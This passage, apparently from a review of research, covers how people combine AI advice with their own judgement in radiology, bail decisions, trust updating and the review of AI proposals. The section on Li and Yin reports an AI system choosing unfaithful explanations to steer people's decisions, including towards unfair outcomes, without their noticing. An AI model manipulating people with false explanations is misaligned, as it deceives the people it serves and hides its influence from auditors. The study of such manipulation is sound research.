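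Seeing the AI's score reduced the average gap between radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18 per cent, but it did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history significantly improved it, reducing their average error by 4 per cent.

The lack of an average effect hides gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if someone ignored the overlap:

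| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error after seeing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Understates the AI's evidence | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Overstates it, but in the right direction | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Gets its direction wrong | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about 0.002, which is almost zero.

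Underweighting alone cannot explain the losses, because someone who moves too little towards good evidence still moves in the right direction. Radiologists improved most when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, and they did so by lowering their probabilities. This counts against the idea that fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis makes them raise their probabilities but never lower them.

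Radiologists in the experiment could not harm a patient, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. The experiment is therefore well suited to studying beliefs, but it provides little evidence about how liability affects radiologists at work.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's score. For lung opacities, if missing a case is harmful enough, the best policy involves a radiologist in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without the AI. These results depend on the 2019 classifier, which had no access to the clinical histories that helped the radiologists. If a newer AI could read those histories, radiologists would add less.

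### Too little reliance or the wrong cases

The radiology model describes how people update their beliefs. Guo and colleagues instead measure how much a person loses by using advice badly, whatever the reason. The earlier example of 100 pictures can illustrate their method. The analyst and the AI were both right on 60 pictures and disagreed on 30. Of those 30, the AI was right on 20 and the analyst on 10.

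Suppose 20 of these disagreements involve daylight pictures, and the AI is right on 18 of them. The other 10 involve pictures taken at dusk, and the AI is right on only 2.

| Decision-maker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Ideal: follows the AI in daylight and the analyst at dusk | 86 |
| Ideal, but allowed to follow the AI in only 15 disagreements | 82 |
| Actual analyst, who follows the AI in 15 disagreements | 77 |

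The baseline is 80, the better score from always following the AI or always following the analyst. The ideal score is 86, so using both well could add at most 6 correct answers. The actual analyst falls 9 short of the ideal. Four of these are reliance loss, because following the AI on the best 15 disagreements would still give only 82. The other five are discrimination loss, because the analyst followed the AI on the wrong pictures. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain of 6 to compare different experiments.

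Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier studies. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely on the AI, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

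In the second study, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal combination of human and AI judgments barely beat the AI alone, so the experiment could show little about how well people combine the two. In the third study, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice came closer to the ideal level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow the advice.

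The ideal score is difficult to calculate when every case is different. In the picture example, the ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right at dusk, but a single hotel review doesn't provide enough data to estimate such a rate. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assume that the observed data show the true probabilities, which can give the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight and exaggerate the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, leads to the same conclusions.

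The method also requires the final answer to be either the person's or the AI's, so it does not suit a radiologist who starts at 30 per cent, sees an AI score of 60 and settles on 40.

### The value of what the AI adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues remove this restriction in a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). They measure how much the best achievable score would rise if an ideal decision-maker knew the AI's prediction in addition to the person's decision. An accurate AI adds little by this measure if the person's decisions already contain the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly distinguishes the value of an AI on its own, which standard tests measure, from its value when combined with what a person knows.

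*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies people who don't know how good the AI's information is compared with their own. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, some strategies guarantee an improvement on average.

Guo and colleagues tested their measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI. They disguised two of the six facts about each house, including the year of its last renovation, so that people could not easily interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent.

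By the researchers' measure, the AI with all six facts could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own estimates, and the other AI by 2.0 points. But the first reduced people's actual errors only slightly more, by 6.2 points against 6.0. (Both reductions exceed the theoretical figures because people's unaided estimates were far from ideal.) The extra information helped people more when the researchers highlighted the facts on which the AI had something to add. The reductions were then 6.9 and 5.3 points.

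A reanalysis of a fake-video experiment shows people leaving more information unused. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the information that an ideal decision-maker could have used, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15 per cent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30 per cent. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses the same measure to train language models to point out information in a text that decision-makers are not using.

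In all of these calculations, the researchers choose the score used to evaluate people. A judge or doctor may have other reasons to follow advice, such as avoiding blame, and could then look irrational by that score while responding sensibly to their own situation.

### What it costs to depart from a recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this kind of pressure. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may face an inquiry or public anger if the defendant commits a crime. The same crime causes the judge less trouble if the algorithm also recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological reason for the same behaviour, that people may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it.

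Suppose the loss from detaining someone needlessly is 1 and the loss from releasing someone who then offends is 3. Without a recommendation, a judge should detain anyone whose risk of offending exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. An extra loss for mistakes made against a recommendation changes this threshold.

| Recommendation | Extra cost of a mistake made against it | Threshold for detention |
|---|---|---|
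| None | 0 | 1/(1 + 3) = 25% |
| Detain | 2 | 1/(1 + 3 + 2) = 17% |
| Release | 1 | (1 + 1)/(1 + 3 + 1) = 40% |

A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20 per cent will release them if there is no recommendation, but detain them if the algorithm recommends it, even if the recommendation gives the judge no new information and the estimate stays at 20 per cent. This change of decision still counts as adoption.

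These extra costs can make advice harmful. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention if its number is above one half. When the judge decides alone, the average loss from wrong decisions is 0.375, using the basic costs of 1 and 3. If the judge uses the recommendation well and faces no extra costs, the loss falls by half to 0.19. The extra costs in the table raise it to 0.20. If the extra costs are so high that the judge always follows the recommendation, the loss is 0.50, because the judge ignores their own number.

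McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if judges are afraid to go against a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention less often than it would choose it if it were deciding alone. They also suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure. Judges can then use their own information without fear of contradicting it, and can infer from the lack of a recommendation that the risk is neither very high nor very low.

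A researcher could test whether advice works through beliefs or through extra costs by asking people for both a probability and a decision, as in the radiology experiment. Advice that works through beliefs changes the probability people report, while advice that works through extra costs changes only the point at which they act. This test assumes that people act on the probabilities they report, which they don't always do. In the rearrest study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, no fixed cut-off connected people's probabilities with their yes-or-no predictions.

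### Judges with and without a risk score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much recommendations changed real decisions. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would receive the PSA.

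*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision. The table uses its counts from 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
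| Signature bond, when the PSA recommended it | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The judges would have matched the PSA in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it. With this rate, the formula from the image-labelling section gives a probability of adoption of about 0.19 (95 per cent interval roughly 0.06 to 0.30).

The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, though it should have risen if judges had mainly feared releasing people against the PSA's advice. Judges set cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it recommended a signature bond, although the second change is small enough to be due to chance. This pattern would fit an added penalty for departing from the PSA's advice in either direction, but it would also fit judges who learned something from the PSA.

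The trial cannot separate these explanations, because judges received the scores and the recommendation together and did not report their own estimates of the risk. A better test would give some judges only the scores. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Albright that comes closer to this by isolating the effect of recommendations on bail decisions. It finds that the recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

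*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as high-risk. If this result is real, a uniform penalty for departing from recommendations cannot fully explain the judges' behaviour, since it would also have made them stricter towards high-risk women.

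### The outcomes nobody sees

To know whether the PSA improved decisions, researchers have to count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can observe the first mistake but not the second, because people given cash bail either stay in jail or pay and go free with money at stake, which may change what they do. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

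Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still measure the change in needless bail. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, 60 receive a signature bond and behave well when the judge does not see the PSA, and 63 do when the judge sees it. If 80 in every 100 would behave well on a signature bond, the judge needlessly sets bail for 20 people without the PSA and 17 with it. If only 70 would, the numbers are 10 and 7. The PSA prevents three needless bail decisions in either case, although the total number is unknown. The calculation works because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average.

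The other kind of mistake can be observed. If, without the PSA, 15 people receive a signature bond and misbehave, and with it 17 do, the PSA adds two such mistakes. If both kinds are equally bad, the PSA leads to one fewer mistake in total per 100 cases.

The method requires the PSA to affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. A judge who told a defendant that the PSA had rated them likely to flee could break this condition.

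In the real data, the PSA did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. According to McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge who understands a recommendation and faces no extra penalty for departing from it should do at least as well with it as without it. Extra penalties could have cancelled out a benefit, but there are simpler explanations. Judges may have learned little from the PSA. They may also have counted a defendant's criminal record twice, once from the file and again through the PSA, as the radiologists did with the X-ray. With so little adoption, any effect on accuracy was also likely to be small.

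### What if the algorithm decided alone?

Judges made every decision in the trial, so the PSA's performance alone is harder to estimate. In 195 of the cases where judges did not see the PSA, they chose a signature bond when it would have recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are known. In another 89, they set cash bail when the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved with a signature bond.

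Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by calculating the best and worst possible results for the PSA. In the best case, all 89 people would have behaved well and the PSA was right about all of them. Even then, it would have made more mistakes than the judges if fewer than 53 of the other 195 people misbehaved. The full method also uses the cases in which judges saw the PSA, which narrows the range further. They find that the PSA alone would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crimes significantly less accurately than judges did, whether or not the judges saw it. A large language model also did worse than the judges, although newer models may do better than the one in this 2024 study.

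The comparison of error rates counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the result may partly reflect a difference in values. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while unaided judges set it in 25 per cent. A county that considered a violent crime much worse than a needless bail decision might prefer the stricter policy despite its higher error rate. The 2020 analysis also reports that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. The PSA also gives only one recommendation for three different risks. If it recommends bail because someone is likely to miss court, and that person would have missed court but not committed a violent crime, the recommendation counts as right for one outcome and wrong for the other.

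*Triage Score* (2026) reports a newer trial in Utah that gives a single estimate instead of a range of possible results. The researchers have all the information judges had when they made each decision, including the written statements police use to justify an arrest. They assume that nothing else that affected the decisions also predicts how defendants would behave. This assumption lets them estimate how well judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone would do. The estimates would be wrong if a judge knew something important about a defendant that was not in the file.

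## Repeated use: how a person's view of an AI's reliability changes

The radiology and bail models take a person's opinion of the AI as given. But a radiologist who uses the same software every day sees some of its findings confirmed and others refuted, and each result may change how readily they accept the next one.

### Counting successes and failures

The simplest standard for learning from experience is a running count. A user starts with an expected reliability p₀ and a prior strength S, which is the number of imaginary past results that this expectation is worth. After the user has seen some real results, their expected reliability should be:

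(S × p₀ + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Statisticians call this Beta-Bernoulli updating. A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes, and the beta distribution represents the user's uncertainty about how likely each outcome is. The table shows what three users should believe after the AI has been right three times and wrong once.

| Expected reliability at the start | Prior strength S | Expected reliability after 3 successes and 1 failure |
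|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 10 | 57% |
| 80% | 10 | 79% |

The first two users start with the same expectation, but the second holds it more firmly and so changes it less. The third expected the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, so a record of 75 per cent falls slightly short. The order of the results makes no difference.

A plain count is the right standard only if the AI's reliability stays the same. Suppose the second user sees 90 successes and 10 failures, and then a faulty update makes the AI wrong every time. After 10 more failures, the formula still gives 79 per cent. Someone who gave recent results more weight would notice the problem sooner.

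Users also need to see the results. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people find out whether the AI was right only when they act, for example by taking a biopsy. In this model, even a rational person may overrule a good AI for ever. For example, a user might be right 55 per cent of the time alone, expect the AI to be right 60 per cent of the time, and have an S of 5. One failure lowers that expectation to 50 per cent, so the user stops consulting the AI and learns nothing more about it. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time has a one in five chance of failing on its first try, and the user's log might then contain hundreds of rejections based on that one failure.

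### How far people move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this standard. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images, with ten trials of each. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

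Participants' ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. Those who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to use its answers. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task also predicted a rating 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over seems reasonable, because an AI's skill at one task is at least weak evidence of its skill at another, though Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task.

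The finding that people moved half as far as they should depends on S, which the researchers had to estimate. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe after one right answer or one wrong one from the AI. Someone who would move from 60 to 64 after a right answer has an S of 9. This method worked for 440 of the 720 sets of ten trials, and the researchers assumed an S of 10 for another 216. If a participant's S in one of those 216 sets was really 20, their first ratings would move only about half as far as the benchmark even if they followed the formula.

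### When the rating does not move

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same 7,200 trials and finds that 67.3 per cent of ratings did not change after feedback. This result does not depend on S. The paper also reports an updating slope, which is how far ratings moved for each point of movement in the benchmark. The slope was 0.49 overall but 0.95 among the ratings that changed. The overall slope therefore combines many ratings that did not change with a smaller number that moved about as far as the formula required.

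Biswas and colleagues describe these data with a two-part model, also called a hurdle model. The first part estimates the chance that a rating changes at all, and the second estimates the size and direction of any change.

In the first part, the main influence on whether users change their rating is surprise, measured as the gap between their belief and the result. For a user who expects the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.2 after a success and 0.8 after a failure. In the fitted model, this makes the odds of a change about 2.2 times as high after a failure. If such users changed their rating after 25 of every 100 successes, they would change it after about 43 of every 100 failures. In the second part, a changed rating ends up about 19 points higher after a success than after a failure, given the same starting belief.

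It would be easy to conclude that people either ignore feedback or learn from it almost perfectly. Biswas and colleagues warn against this, because a rating can stay the same while the belief behind it changes. Suppose a user with an S of 15 follows the formula exactly but rounds every rating to the nearest ten. The AI succeeds four times in a row:

| | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
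|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private belief | 50 | 53 | 56 | 58 | 61 |
| Reported rating | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

This user learns from every result, yet three of the four ratings show no change. The other moves by 10 points when the belief has moved by only 3. Rounding therefore produces too many unchanged ratings and exaggerates the slope among the rest. Participants who were tired or didn't think a small change was worth reporting could produce a similar pattern.

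Some participants probably failed to learn. Those whose ratings never changed over the 30 trials had seen results as surprising as everyone else's, but by the end of a task their ratings were 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for the others. However, they may have changed their minds without moving the slider. One test is whether people use the AI less after a failure even when their rating stays the same.

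The researchers also compared 18 possible rules for how ratings change, including rules with rounding, thresholds and stronger reactions to bad news. In the main comparison, "no change" best described 36 per cent of the ten-trial sequences. But ten trials are too few to identify a person's rule with confidence. When they simulated people who followed a known rule, their method correctly identified "no change" 60 per cent of the time and several other rules less than 20 per cent of the time.

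### Ratings as a random walk

Researchers have also used the quantum account of an unstated preference to model how people rate an AI's reliability. *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2023) compares this account with a Markov model. Participants looked at photographs of real and computer-generated faces, judged whether each face was real, and then saw the AI's judgement. They rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100 after each of 20 blocks of 28 faces.

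The researchers simulated the AI with a program that agreed with the participant on 75 per cent of faces in each block and disagreed on the rest, regardless of the correct answer. Participants did not learn which faces were real, so the ratings show how people respond to an AI that agrees with them, which may differ from how they respond to one that is right.

The two models in the study divide the rating scale into 11 levels. In the Markov random walk, the person is always at one level and can move only to the level above or below. The researchers made upward moves more likely than downward ones, so the predicted rating rises and then settles. In the quantum random walk, the person is in a superposition of all the levels, and the amplitudes reflect off the ends of the scale, so the predicted rating keeps rising and falling.

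Seven people took part, but Roeder and colleagues report results for only one, whom they describe as representative. They chose the models' parameters by trial and error instead of formally fitting them. They measured fit by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The table gives this error in levels, each about 9 points on the original scale.

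| Version | Markov error | Quantum error |
|---|---|---|
| All levels equally likely at the start | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Start centred on the person's first rating | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Same start, with a direct link between the top and bottom levels in the quantum model | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The abstract reports that the quantum model predicted the ratings better, but it did so in only one of the three versions, by 0.08 levels, or less than one point out of 100. The best version of each model had the same error. The researchers also say that the link between the top and bottom levels improved the quantum predictions, although it raised the error from 0.92 to 1.28. They argue that a single error figure does not show a pattern in which ratings swing at first, as in the quantum model, and later settle, as in the Markov model. That may be true, but one person's ratings are not enough to establish it.

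Neither model used information about when the AI agreed or disagreed. A follow-up paper, *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025), added this information and analysed data from 34 participants. In the new quantum model, each agreement pushes the amplitudes towards higher ratings and each disagreement pushes them towards lower ones. If the participant does not answer in time, the amplitudes spread out in both directions. After each block, the model restarts from the rating the participant has just given.

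The average error was between 3 and 6 points out of 100, with four parameters fitted to each person. This is much smaller than the error in the first study, but van der Meer and colleagues did not fit a Markov model for comparison or test their model on ratings they had not used to fit it. Because the model restarts from the latest rating, it only has to predict the change over one block. A rule that always predicts no change would be a useful comparison, and the many unchanged ratings in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggest it could be hard to beat.

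If every block contained the planned 21 agreements and 7 disagreements, the running percentage of agreements would move steadily towards 75 per cent. Large swings would then have to come from the order of the trials, missed answers or careless use of the slider. A better test would give different people the same 28 results in different orders to show whether order matters. A Markov model that also distinguished agreements from disagreements could respond to order too, so the researchers would still have to compare it with the quantum model.

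### Trust as a hidden state

Asking for ratings interrupts the work and, as Torner found, can change how much people rely on a system. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* instead infers trust from people's choices. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between unobserved states that each make accepting a recommendation more or less likely.

Suppose there are two states. People accept the AI's advice 90 per cent of the time when their trust is high and 50 per cent when it is low. An observer who initially considers the two states equally likely sees a user accept some advice. The chance that the user's trust is high rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent. The advice then turns out to be wrong. If wrong advice moves 30 per cent of high-trust users to low trust and 10 per cent of low-trust users to high trust, the chance of high trust falls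 to:

0.64 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.10 = 0.49

The observer should therefore expect the user to accept the next piece of advice with a probability of about 69 per cent (0.49 × 0.90 + 0.51 × 0.50).

The published model has three states, and its probabilities also depend on the task and the person's background. The researchers fitted it to data from 245 people who each predicted whether 20 strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right about 15 of the 20, and participants learned the correct answer after each decision. The model predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting better than five alternatives did. These included a neural network and a model in which people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of accepting advice. Removing the results of earlier advice from the model made its predictions worse than removing the details of the task did.

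The researchers labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted advice. They did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI. They also had no record of how participants would have answered the 20 tasks without the AI, so people in the "high trust" state may have accepted advice more often partly because their own judgement tended to match the AI's.

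The estimated movements between states are another reason to be cautious about the labels. As one would expect, people with high trust were 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice. But people with low trust were also more likely to stay in that state after accepting correct advice, by 19 points. The researchers don't discuss this result. It could be noise, since low-trust users accept advice least often and so provide the least data, or the hidden state could be something other than trust. Higher penalties for mistakes made people more likely to stay in the same state, but only by 2 to 4 points.

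Participants in this experiment received feedback whether or not they accepted the advice. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses a hidden-state model for a setting where a person either lets a robot make a delivery or does it manually, and sees how the robot performs only in the first case. The person's trust also depends on the message the robot displays after a failure, so the system's designers can influence trust without making the robot more reliable.

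### Advice that allows for rejection

If a model can predict when people will reject advice, an AI system can use its predictions to choose what to recommend. This may be worthwhile because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show, the best advice for someone who always follows it may harm someone who follows only some of it. In their model, called an adherence-aware decision process, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

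Suppose a doctor's usual treatment cures 80 patients in 100. A new drug cures 90 if the doctor also changes the follow-up care, but only 40 if the doctor gives the usual follow-up. An AI recommends the new drug and then the new follow-up, and the doctor follows each recommendation with probability θ. The number of patients cured is:

(1 − θ) × 80 + θ × [θ × 90 + (1 − θ) × 40]

If the doctor always follows the advice, 90 patients recover. If θ is 0.7, 76.5 recover, fewer than with no advice. The AI should therefore recommend the new drug only if θ is above 0.8, and otherwise let the doctor use the usual treatment. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can cause arbitrarily large harm.

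θ plays the same part here as the probability of adoption in the image-labelling section, where an agreement rate of 85 per cent could go with a probability of only 0.5. An AI system that mistook that agreement rate for θ would recommend the new drug when it shouldn't.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field study of Alibaba warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers had more than a 50 per cent chance of overruling the software. Overruling fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. Workers agreed more often because the researchers had changed the recommendations to suit them, so the increase is not a sign that they had come to trust the software more.

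Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, extend the idea to people whose willingness to follow advice changes. The AI estimates a person's hidden state, which may include self-confidence and openness to advice, and considers how each recommendation will affect it. They prove limits on how much performance suffers when the AI's model of the person is only approximately right. However, they assume the person never has information the AI lacks. This excludes one of the main reasons for giving a person the final decision, and an AI designed on that assumption would treat a doctor's well-founded objection as an obstacle.

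A system can also try to change what people believe about it. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) designed a controller for self-driving cars that estimates how willing another driver thinks the car is to give way. The car then drives in a way that discourages the driver from taking advantage of it, while trying not to become so unpredictable that the driver stops trusting it.

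### Explanations chosen to change the decision

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether an AI system could steer people without changing its recommendations. Participants predicted people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether short texts were biased or toxic. Each recommendation came with an explanation that scored how much each fact or word contributed.

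The researchers trained a small neural network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task. It predicted a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation, and was right 65 to 79 per cent of the time. A program then searched for the explanation most likely to lead a person to a decision chosen in advance. The scores in the new explanation had to point towards the AI's recommendation overall, but they did not have to reflect how the AI had reached it.

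In one test, the researchers tried to make people's decisions less fair, for example by choosing explanations to make participants predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women. Compared with standard explanations, these significantly increased the difference in error rates between groups in the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks. The effect in the toxic-text task was weaker and could have been due to chance.

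In another test, they altered the explanations with the aim of getting people to combine the AI's prediction with their own independent judgement. The altered explanations made participants more accurate in every task except the toxic-text one, where people given standard explanations were already right more than 80 per cent of the time. The altered explanations were no more truthful in this test than in the first. A hospital using this method would have to decide whether better diagnoses justified giving its doctors false reasons for them.

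Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation and couldn't compare the two, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone looking for manipulation could detect it. Participants received the same recommendations whichever explanations they saw, so an auditor would find no trace of the manipulation in a log of recommendations and decisions unless the log also recorded the explanations.

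## Approving targets and AI agents' actions: what a record of approval shows

Organisations that keep a human in the loop can usually produce a log of how often that person approved the AI's proposals. The approval rate alone is not very informative, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the correct ones. An inattentive reviewer rejects 6 per cent of all proposals at random.

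| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 941 | 940 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 10 | 47 |
| Wrong proposals among those rejected | 40 of 59 | 3 of 60 |

Both reviewers approve about 94 per cent of proposals, but the careful one lets through errors in 1 per cent of all cases and the inattentive one in 4.7 per cent. A supervisor could tell them apart by asking an expert to re-examine 20 proposals that each reviewer rejected. About 14 of the careful reviewer's rejections would be justified, compared with one of the inattentive reviewer's. This check requires an expert who can establish the right answer, and it's useless with a reviewer who never rejects anything.

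### Planting errors

The supervisor could also plant known errors among the real proposals. Five would be enough to distinguish these two reviewers. The careful one would catch at least three of the five 94 per cent of the time, and the inattentive one would do so about once in 500 tests. Smaller differences require many more planted errors. The supervisor would need to plant about 80 for each reviewer to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing one who catches 80 per cent of errors from one who catches 60 per cent.

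The test is valid only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A supervisor who mislabels lorries as tanks will learn whether analysts look at the picture, but not whether they would notice that the picture is three years old. Supervisors also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. They have to make sure that reviewers can't recognise the planted cases and that approving one has no effect.

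Planting many errors to test reviewers can change how they review. Adding 50 errors to the 1,000 proposals would double the odds that a proposal is wrong. If the careful reviewer noticed this and adjusted as signal detection theory prescribes, they would catch 86 per cent of errors instead of 80, and reject 3.5 per cent of correct proposals instead of 2. The test would then overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

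### Measuring the person's share of the outcome

Planted errors measure how well a person catches mistakes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much the person affects what happens. Their model uses entropy, which is a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If X is the person's choice and Y is the system's classification, then:

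human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's classification. Douer and Meyer call the ratio H(X | Y) / H(X) the person's comparative causal responsibility.

For example, a system classifies 50 of 100 objects as targets, and the operator fires at 45 of those 50 and at 5 of the others. The operator fires half the time overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. The chance of firing is 90 per cent for objects classified as targets and 10 per cent for the others, so the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore 47 per cent. The next table gives the share for other operators who also fire half the time.

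| How often the operator does what the system recommends | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

An operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent, so a high share is not necessarily good. Nor does a low share prove that the operator relied on the system. If an expert and a system are each right 99 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, they will agree on about 98 per cent of objects, and the expert's share will be only 14 per cent even if the expert never looked at the system's answer. The formula measures how predictable the person's choices are, which is the same as influence only if the system is the reason for the agreement.

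The formula also fails on a typical approval log, which contains only the system's proposals. If Y is always "approve this", knowing Y doesn't help predict what the reviewer will do, so the careful and inattentive reviewers in the first example would both have a share of 100 per cent. To use the model, an investigator also needs the cases the system examined but did not propose.

### When the system is much better than the person

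Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to calculate the share an ideal operator would have, where an ideal operator adjusts the criterion for firing to each message from the system. They assume that the operator and the system observe different features of each object, and that the operator and the designers agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. In their main example, the ideal operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the system's d', which measures its ability to tell targets from other objects, is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. The operator still has full authority to overrule the system but seldom has a good reason to do so.

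In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared these predictions with the behaviour of 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green signal showed the system's classification. The researchers set d', a measure of how well the students and the system could each tell defective items from intact ones, at either 1 or 2.3.

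| Student's d' | System's d' | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row, where students with a poor view of the items had a much better system to help them. They kept far more influence than they should have, which lowered their combined d' to 2.0. They would have done better by copying the system. Another 30 students in the same situation had a share of 43 per cent.

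Those 30 students also used an equally sensitive system with a much lower threshold for showing red. It flagged nearly every defective item, but also 65 per cent of the intact ones. The human share rose to 85 per cent, because the students had to sort out the false alarms. A manufacturer could therefore increase the human share by making its system raise more false alarms, although its users would be no better at the task.

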